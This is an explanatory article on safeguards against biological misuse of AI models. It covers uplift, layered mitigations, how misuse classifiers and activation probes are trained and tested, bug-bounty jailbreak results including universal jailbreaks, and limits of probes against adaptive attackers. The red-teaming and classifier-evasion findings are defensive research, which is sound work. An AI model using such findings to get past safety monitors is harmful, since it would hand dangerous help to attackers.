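# Biosecurity classifiers and safeguards for AI models, and when controls on biological misuse should escalate

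## What biological uplift means and which safeguards exist

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, which can answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field, including biology. A model that helps a scientist plan an experiment, or work out why one failed, could also help someone make a biological weapon. The leading companies have tested their models for this danger since 2023. Since 2025, several of them have also run classifiers, automated systems that check whether users' requests and the model's answers fall in a restricted category. These controls cost money and hinder biologists doing legitimate work. Their value depends first on how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

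### Uplift

That addition is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with the other means the person has. Writers differ on how much of that comparison they include in the definition. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, without comparing them with other sources of help. Anthropic, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), uses a much stricter definition: capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. A model could easily meet the looser definition but not the strict one, so a claim that a model "provides uplift" means little without a stated baseline.

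The oldest baseline for measuring uplift is a search engine. When Anthropic began to raise biological risk in 2023, sceptics answered that Google already offered all the necessary information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He grants that anyone can download a genome, but holds that Google never provided certain key steps or a great deal of practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models went beyond Google on some steps. A controlled experiment from 2023 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a model's help and those written with the internet alone. Both can be true, because a model may provide information that Google doesn't without making an attack plan better.

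A search engine cannot hold a conversation with its user. Anthropic, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that no website can help in real time when an unfamiliar process goes wrong. Amodei compares the kind of help that causes concern to technical support that lasts for weeks or months. On this view, a model that repeats one published fact adds very little, even if the fact looks alarming.

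A human expert could give that sort of support, but few would-be attackers have access to one. Anthropic therefore compares a model's knowledge with that of experts and its usefulness with that of the internet. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year on a test of virology troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues caution, however, that good answers to written questions do not establish that a model can guide anyone through a whole experiment.

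Uplift is harder to judge when the baseline is an older model. If last year's model already gives an answer, blocking it on the new one removes little uplift. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when its fallback passes a flagged request from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. But the comparison can hide a gradual rise, because each release may add little to the one before while the total uplift over a 2022 search engine keeps growing.

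A ratio can be misleading even when the baseline is fixed. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In a hypothetical case, a lone amateur with a one in 100,000 chance of success would still almost certainly fail if a model tripled that chance. A well-equipped team whose chance rose from 20 to 25 per cent would have a much larger absolute gain, even though its chance grew by only a quarter. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that states may get less relative uplift than other actors, but that a modest improvement in their hands could still matter more.

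### Novices and experts

Discussion of the risk focuses on two kinds of user, a novice who wants help with a known threat and a skilled, funded team that wants help with a new one. Anthropic's capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which it calls for stricter safeguards, are divided the same way. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

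Real people fall in between, and uplift probably does not change linearly with skill. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a complete beginner, because that person can ask precise questions and judge the answers. An expert from a neighbouring field can use a model to work in an unfamiliar one. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A lone actor still has to do the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory may bypass identity checks and monitoring altogether. Amodei sets his threshold for concern near the lower end of this range, at the point where a model without safeguards could take someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. In January 2026 he thought models were likely approaching that point.

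According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models fell well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed its safeguards at novices and known weapons. Anthropic could no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models, and it put much broader restrictions on Fable 5.

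### The ability and motive argument

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. For biological weapons, only a small number of highly trained people have had the ability until now, and Amodei suspects that they are less likely than others to want to use it. He therefore worries about unskilled people gaining it, even though a state programme could do much more. Somebody with the ability today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, and Amodei names Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded capture for nearly twenty years as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American letter attacks of 2001. They became huge stories partly because such people are so unusual.

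A sufficiently capable model would break this link by giving the ability to people who have only the motive. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 has the ability and one in 100,000 has the motive. If the two traits were independent, one person in ten billion would have both, and fewer would if the traits tend to exclude each other. If everyone had the ability, the figure would rise to one in 100,000. In a world of eight billion people, that is an increase from less than one person to 80,000.

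Many terrorists have been fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's argument. He explains this as a selection effect. If an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, whatever the pattern in the general population. This logic is sound, but it also means that the record of successful attacks cannot confirm his view. Failed attempts are more informative. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. It failed despite having the motive, the organisation and a senior member trained in virology.

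Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who gain the ability to carry out a biological attack may not use it. Most individual attackers are disturbed and behave unpredictably, and a biological attack has little appeal for them. It could well infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of patience, even with a model's guidance. Amodei adds that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

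Amodei nonetheless calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used language models, though not for biological attacks. Ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will put in a great deal of time and effort. Even a rare motive only has to lead to an attack once. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he argues that the risk, added up over millions of people and a few years, is serious.

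The argument looks strongest for small, committed groups with some training, and weaker for the solitary misfit Amodei discusses most. Amodei doesn't estimate how many disturbed loners would persist through a months-long project, and if very few would, the 80,000 in the calculation above shrinks to almost nothing. The objection is much weaker for organised groups. They already have patience, and Aum suggests that such a group can have nearly everything except competence.

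### Dual-use knowledge

If nobody can count on motive, the remaining option is to limit ability. This is difficult in biology because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines: to make one, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Out of context, a question from either project could look alarming, and a dangerous question can look like part of legitimate research.

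A user's stated purpose is a limited guide to the risk of a request. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since skilled actors can present their work as plausible research. Some may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

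Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development, though it did not assert that any of them intended harm. In two of these cases, its classifier allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, and this was specialist research on new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that when intent is this hard to judge, a classifier alone cannot prevent harm while still allowing beneficial research.

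### The layers of protection

Companies therefore combine several imperfect measures. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), sorted them by whether they act on the model itself, on the system around it or on the world outside. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, and it listed limits for every measure:

- Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before a model learns it. Vaccine research draws on much of the same knowledge, however, and a model may infer what is missing from harmless material.
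- In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. The training changes the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, which is why a jailbreak, a way of getting help that the safeguards should refuse, can work at all.
- Classifiers check requests and answers as they pass. They add delay, and they produce false positives, harmless requests that they flag by mistake.
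- Account monitoring looks for patterns over time and can pick out a user whose individual messages all seem innocent. Doing this without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research is difficult.
- Vetted access, or trusted access, gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions in their field. Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, after staff had checked their organisation's legitimacy and information security, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions.
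- Security for the model's files keeps thieves from copying a model and running it without its classifiers. The Forum left this out of its taxonomy, but Anthropic has a separate security standard for it.
- Outside the AI system altogether, companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequence and the customer. Amodei noted in January 2026 that no US federal rule required them to, and cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing a dangerous viral sequence.

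The case for combining these measures depends on them failing for different reasons. If three layers each miss one harmful attempt in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attempts. Refusal training and classifiers probably share some weaknesses, since both depend on language models interpreting much the same text. A DNA supplier checks a physical order and the customer placing it, so its mistakes should be largely unrelated to those of the other two. Patchy DNA screening is therefore a bigger gap than its place at the end of the list suggests.

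### Chronology

- **2023:** Anthropic and OpenAI publish the first company frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's measured abilities.
- **2024:** At a summit in Seoul in May, AI developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promise to publish frameworks of this kind.
- **2025:** In May Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including classifiers that work in real time.
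- **Mid-2026:** Anthropic launches Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests blocked, and in August retrains the classifier, which cuts biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests.
- **Late 2026:** Anthropic establishes a biology access programme that it developed with the US government, and by the end of the year its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards.

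## How a misuse classifier is built and run

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests has to work out how to be useful while also recognising when it shouldn't help, all in a conversation that the user steers. A classifier only has to recognise when the model shouldn't help. Its developer can make it stricter or rewrite its rules without retraining the main model. The classifier can check the answer as well as the question, so a request that looked harmless gets another check once the model starts to respond.

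Anthropic has published its method in some detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement.

### From written rules to training examples

Building a misuse classifier starts with a constitution, the written rules that set out which content to restrict and which to allow. The chemical-weapons version allows content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and restricts content such as how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals. The allowed list is meant to stop the classifier from treating all chemistry as suspicious, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting needless refusals.

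A classifier learns from labelled examples, and few real conversations fall in the restricted categories. Sharma and colleagues therefore had a language model write the examples. They used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary version of Claude would have declined to write the restricted examples. The helpful-only model wrote requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals.

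The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated process generated more attacks to train the classifier on. To keep false positives down, the researchers added a large pool of harmless questions and answers, which came from outside contractors, not users' conversations.

Staff can update a classifier quickly by editing the rules and generating a new set of examples when their view of the threat changes. However, a mistake in the rules passes straight into the training data. Synthetic conversations may also differ from what scientists actually type, and Cunningham and colleagues later listed data closer to real traffic among the likely improvements.

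### Training and live checks

The first version used two classifiers, both language models that the researchers had adapted to the task. The input classifier assessed the user's whole prompt. Chatbots display an answer as they generate it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and holding back the text until the end would make the service feel slow. The output classifier therefore estimated at every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

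Each training example carried one label for the complete answer. The researchers penalised the gap between that label and the classifier's estimate at every token, and added up the penalties. They also included a loss term for next-word prediction, to limit how far training distorted the underlying language model.

The system cannot resume an answer once it has stopped it, so whether an answer is stopped depends on the highest estimate so far. Scoring each token separately during training doesn't quite match this. Training on the running maximum gave better results but could be unstable, because the classifier then learned only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues began with separate scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

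To choose the thresholds for the updated version of the system, the researchers first set limits on false positives, meaning harmless requests that the system refuses. They then tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT.

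A simpler option is to give a capable model written instructions to act as a classifier, with no special training. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. Larger classifiers and more training data generally improved the results.

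### The tests of early 2025

The first prototype put security ahead of everything else. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, and 183 actively took part. The researchers chose ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons whose answers would not themselves be hazardous, and the testers tried to get answers to them. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that reliably draws out detailed answers across most of a restricted field. The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs at about 4,700 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The paper cautiously uses the low end of that range for its headline figure of "over 3,000" hours.

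An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have given, and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much detail. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, the best tester succeeded on six questions across all of their reports. One report seemed at first to have beaten the system, but its apparent success came from a fault in how the researchers had deployed the system.

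Sharma and colleagues argue that an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step is still badly off, because a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In a simplified case with ten steps that all need a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. With a universal jailbreak they would not be, since a method that works on one question would probably work on the next, and this is why the tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

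The same exercise provides some of the best evidence that a separate system adds protection. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different sets of safeguards. With no safeguards, about 16 per cent succeeded, a figure that is probably low because many prompts had drifted from the original question. Refusal training alone reduced it only to about 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5 per cent. The two classifiers may share some weaknesses, but in this test they mostly failed on different prompts.

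The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a product. Its success showed only that a classifier this strict can resist determined people for two months.

Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, with a longer list of allowed content, recalibrated thresholds and the smaller classifiers. They tested this version automatically, using synthetic jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Refusal training alone let 86 per cent of the attempts through, and the classifiers reduced that to 4.4 per cent. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Compute use rose by 23.7 per cent.

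These figures are for a classifier that covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 per cent. Even the chemical-only classifier affected chemistry questions more noticeably than general traffic.

No group of human testers had yet attacked the practical version, so Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons and spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal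 jailbreak and another a borderline case.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker could find out whether an answer was right only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. Even so, participants broke a usable classifier in under a week for modest prizes, after a far stricter one had survived two months. The larger number of participants, 13,960 in total, may partly explain the difference.

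### Judging an answer in its conversation

The output classifier in the first version read the model's answer without the prompt. Further testing by Anthropic found that this missed some harmful exchanges, which a classifier can recognise only by reading the prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches as it appears, with the whole conversation as context.

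Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the new one. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The rate per query fell by more than half, but the evidence for an improvement is limited, because at the older system's rate 226,000 queries would have produced only about four such vulnerabilities.

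The exchange classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run than the older system, which had used a small model to read the answers. The exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized model to read the whole exchange.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every word is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first, about a third of the size and cost of the second, checked everything and passed on suspicious exchanges. The second decided whether to block them.

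A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the researchers could make that stage very sensitive. It sent about 10 per cent of traffic to the better classifier. An exchange that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the better classifier, so the researchers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test collections.

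The cascade matched the exchange classifier's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, with 5 in 569,000 queries, and used less than a fifth of the compute. No single jailbreak from the paid programme got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The first stage used a third as much compute as the second on the same traffic, but it ran on all traffic, while the second ran on only a tenth. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining compute. To save much more, the researchers needed a first check that used almost no compute.

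### Probes

A misuse classifier can reuse computation from the model it protects. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

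Training a probe to score an answer as it is being generated raises a problem that also affected the 2025 output classifier. Suppose two conversations have the same opening, but only one becomes dangerous. That conversation is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless.

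Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. They also weighted the error at each position in the text in proportion to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the averaged score at that position and *τ* is a constant set to 1. A position with a score of +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore treat the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with little penalty, but it is penalized heavily for confidently flagging a conversation that never turns harmful. This worked better than the running-maximum method from the first paper.

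The best probe, which used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks when run on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. It beat the small first-stage classifier and almost matched the larger one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than either, which is a drawback in a tool that biologists will encounter every day.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier could each make up for some of the other's errors.

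Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the same work, argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can shape a model's output more easily than its internal activity. This is plausible if the attacker can only type prompts, but it is still a conjecture about future attackers, and Google DeepMind's results with probes, described below, are less encouraging.

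### The production system and its results

In the final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange. About 5.5 per cent of traffic goes to a second stage, where a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with costs shown relative to the older classifiers, which are set at 100.

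| System | Relative cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A single vulnerability is too few to show that the production system is more secure than the cascade. Together, the three newer designs had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is reasonable evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic changed half of the test questions and the reward system between rounds.

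In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the production system refused 0.05 per cent of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as an 87 per cent drop from the original classifiers, which is correct when measured against the 0.38 percentage points in the first paper. But that figure came from a small sample with a different set of rules, and it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared with the older system in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused a slightly smaller share of queries than the final one.

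An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few users. If one conversation in a hundred concerned biology and all refusals occurred in those conversations, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean refusing one biology conversation in twenty. The rate depends on the rules as well as the technology, as Fable 5's much broader rules showed.

### What the classifiers cost

Moving to the exchange classifier raised the relative cost in the table from 100 to 150. The cascade then cut it to 27.8, a reduction by a factor of 5.4. Most of that reduction came from a newer second-stage classifier with better engineering around it, which Cunningham and colleagues report would by itself have cut the cost to about 50. Adding the cheap first stage cut it from about 50 to 27.8. Replacing the first stage with a probe and sending about half as much traffic to the second stage reduced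 the cost by a further factor of eight, to 3.5.

That last figure is easy to misread as 3.5 per cent of the cost of running Claude. It means 3.5 per cent of what the older classifiers cost. Three other published figures do compare classifiers with the models they protect, and they seem to conflict:

- **23.7 per cent** is what the practical version from early 2025 added to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
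- **About 1 per cent** is Anthropic's estimate of what the production system would add if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.
- **"Close to 5%"** is Amodei's figure, from January 2026, for the classifiers' share of total inference costs, the costs of running a model for its users, in some of Anthropic's models.

The first two figures are fairly consistent. If the older classifiers added 23.7 per cent, then 3.5 per cent of that is about 0.8 per cent, which is close to 1. The match is only rough because Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the models between the two papers. The percentage also depends on the size of the main model, since the same classifier adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small model than a large one.

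Amodei's figure is a share of the total cost. Measured the same way, the 23.7 per cent increase is about 19 per cent. Amodei doesn't name the models or the kind of classifier he means, but his figure would fit something like the two-stage cascade. At 27.8 per cent of the older cost, the cascade would add about 6.6 per cent to the cost of the model, which is about 6 per cent of the total. If that guess is right, the three figures show that the cost fell steeply over about a year.

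The fall in cost also weakens Amodei's concern that competing companies will drop their classifiers to save money, since nothing obliges them to keep them. A company would be strongly tempted to save a fifth of its computing bill but much less tempted to save a hundredth. The main remaining reason to drop classifiers would be that refusals drive customers away.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's monitors

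OpenAI also checks traffic in two stages, but its first stage only identifies the topic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Anything on those topics goes to a second model, called a safety reasoner. It determines where the response to the user falls in a written list of threats, and blocks the response if it falls in a high-risk category.

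Anthropic's probe, by contrast, looks for harm from the start. Topic is easier to recognise than harm, so a first stage that checks for topic, like OpenAI's, should miss fewer harmful conversations. But it also sends all the harmless biology conversations it recognises to the more expensive model, which has to separate them from the harmful ones. A topic check suits a general service, where biology is a small part of the traffic, but would save very little at a company whose customers were mostly biologists.

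OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations. Some help identify the topic. Others, which OpenAI reserves for higher-risk uses, look for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks it. After a false alarm, the user has only a short wait if the second check is correct. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A company that uses probes therefore has to repeat some of the work with every release.

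OpenAI also keeps the biology refusal training of its main model separate from the training of its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail in the same places. In OpenAI's tests of the main model without its monitors, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe biology requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The classifiers are there to catch the remaining unsafe responses. Attackers look for these failures and repeat them, so a test average understates what they can achieve.

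Google DeepMind's published work on probes covers cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings shaped the probes Google has since deployed against cyberattacks. Their cascade uses two thresholds to allow prompts with very low probe scores, flag those with very high scores, and send only the uncertain cases in between to a full language model. Anthropic's production system always runs a second check when the probe's score is high, so it is less likely to refuse a harmless request that the probe has confidently misjudged.

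With the language model handling about 8 per cent of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than the language model did alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues also had to change how the probe classifies very long prompts. They got better results by relying on the highest-scoring parts of the text than by averaging over all of it. Training on long prompts, the obvious alternative, increased training costs more than tenfold.

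Kramár and colleagues are more cautious than Anthropic about the security of probes. They found that probes can become unreliable when real traffic differs from the training data, and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's better results may be due to the separate classifier that judges every exchange its probe flags, or to its system monitoring the answer as well as the prompt. The subject may also matter, since Kramár and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because harmful requests there closely resemble ordinary defensive work and programming.

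They expect many of their findings to carry over to other kinds of misuse. The general design may well carry over, but a working cyber probe cannot be used for biology without further work. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a later study of probes, extending them to biological weapons would require suitable training data, clear policies and tests specific to that kind of harm.

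## What happens to a flagged request, and how scientists get access

When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model or investigate the account that sent it. For a biologist whose request is flagged by mistake, that choice can matter as much as the classifier's accuracy.

### Refusal, fallback and review

When a request is refused, the user gets no answer, or the answer stops partway through. Refusal works reasonably well for narrow rules, because few legitimate users trigger them, but refusing requests under a rule that covers most of biology would make a model useless to biologists.

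When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a fallback that let a less capable model answer flagged requests. Its classifiers looked for questions about biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, they went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, which lets developers build a model into their own software, flagged prompts were refused unless the developer had turned on a fallback. A question answered in the chat app could therefore be refused in a laboratory's own software.

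Anthropic's Opus models, which serve as fallbacks, have their own biology safeguards. But the fallback model improves over time. By August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The change gave harmless users better answers, but it could also give a malicious user more help after a flag.

Reviewing an account takes longer, but it lets the company consider many messages together and close the account if they form a worrying pattern. It also requires keeping records. Everyone who used Fable 5 at launch had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days.

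Users did not always know when a fallback had happened. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (2026), researchers were furious to learn that Anthropic planned to make some of the switches invisible, and the company soon agreed to alert users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Scientists who report results also need to know which model produced them. The best argument for hiding a switch, that an alert lets an attacker know the classifier has reacted, seems a weak reason to mislead everyone else, since an attacker may well notice the worse answer anyway.

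### The launch block and the August revision

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the new safeguards as deliberately cautious and warned that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. This warning greatly understated the effect on biologists. Anthropic explained in August that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

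At launch the company also said that Fable 5 handled 95 per cent of cases without rerouting them. Both statements can be true, because most people rarely ask about biology. But the 5 per cent that were rerouted is a hundred times the share of queries that Anthropic's production classifier refused in its trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because the 5 per cent also includes requests about cybersecurity and AI engineering, and Anthropic may have counted cases differently from queries.

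Anthropic illustrated the August revision with a diagram that arranges requests from left to right:

- **Clearly benign** content is on the left.
- **The safety margin** comes next. It contains requests that are very likely benign but that Anthropic blocks out of caution.
- **Dual-use** content is further right.
- **Clearly harmful** content is on the far right.

The classifier allows requests on the left of a boundary in this range and sends those on the right to the weaker model. At launch the boundary was so far to the left that even requests that were almost certainly benign went to the weaker model instead of Fable 5. In August Anthropic moved it to the right, which allowed many more benign requests. The classifier still blocked harmful and dual-use content, along with some of the safety margin.

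There are two ways to reduce false alarms, though the diagram shows only a moving boundary. A company can raise the score at which the classifier triggers, which lets through more harmless requests and probably more harmful ones. Or it can improve the classifier so that it gives harmless requests lower scores. Anthropic describes taking the second approach. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, spelled out benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier under the new rules.

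Anthropic says it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" means it may miss some that the previous version caught. The fall in false alarms shows how much more convenient the system became for users, but without a figure for the extra misses, we can't tell whether it also became less secure.

Anthropic has described the 85 per cent reduction in two ways. In August it reported that biology-related fallbacks across its products fell by about 85 per cent in testing. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it said the safeguards fired 85 per cent less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is exact and the test used the same mix of questions before and after, at least 85 per cent of the original fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic later decided to allow. The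 September description is narrower and does not cover professional research.

The benefit is uneven. People asking about a blood test result or a school biology topic should now rarely trigger a fallback, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Virologists gain very little, because requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

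### Why most flags hit innocent users

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if malicious ones are rare, because its small false positive rate applies to so many more requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 10 million requests and 10 of them are malicious. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the others. It will flag 9 or 10 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 500 is malicious.

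The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 9 or 10 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Classifier catches every malicious request | 10 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| False positives fall by 85% | 9 or 10 | 750 | 1 in 80 |
| 1,000 requests are malicious instead of 10 | 950 | 5,000 | 1 in 6 |
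| Broad rule flags 5% of harmless requests | 9 or 10 | 500,000 | 1 in 53,000 |

Catching more attackers barely changes the result, which depends much more on the number of false positives and the number of malicious requests. No company knows how many requests are malicious, and a company that sees 5,000 flags cannot tell from the total whether it has ten attackers or none.

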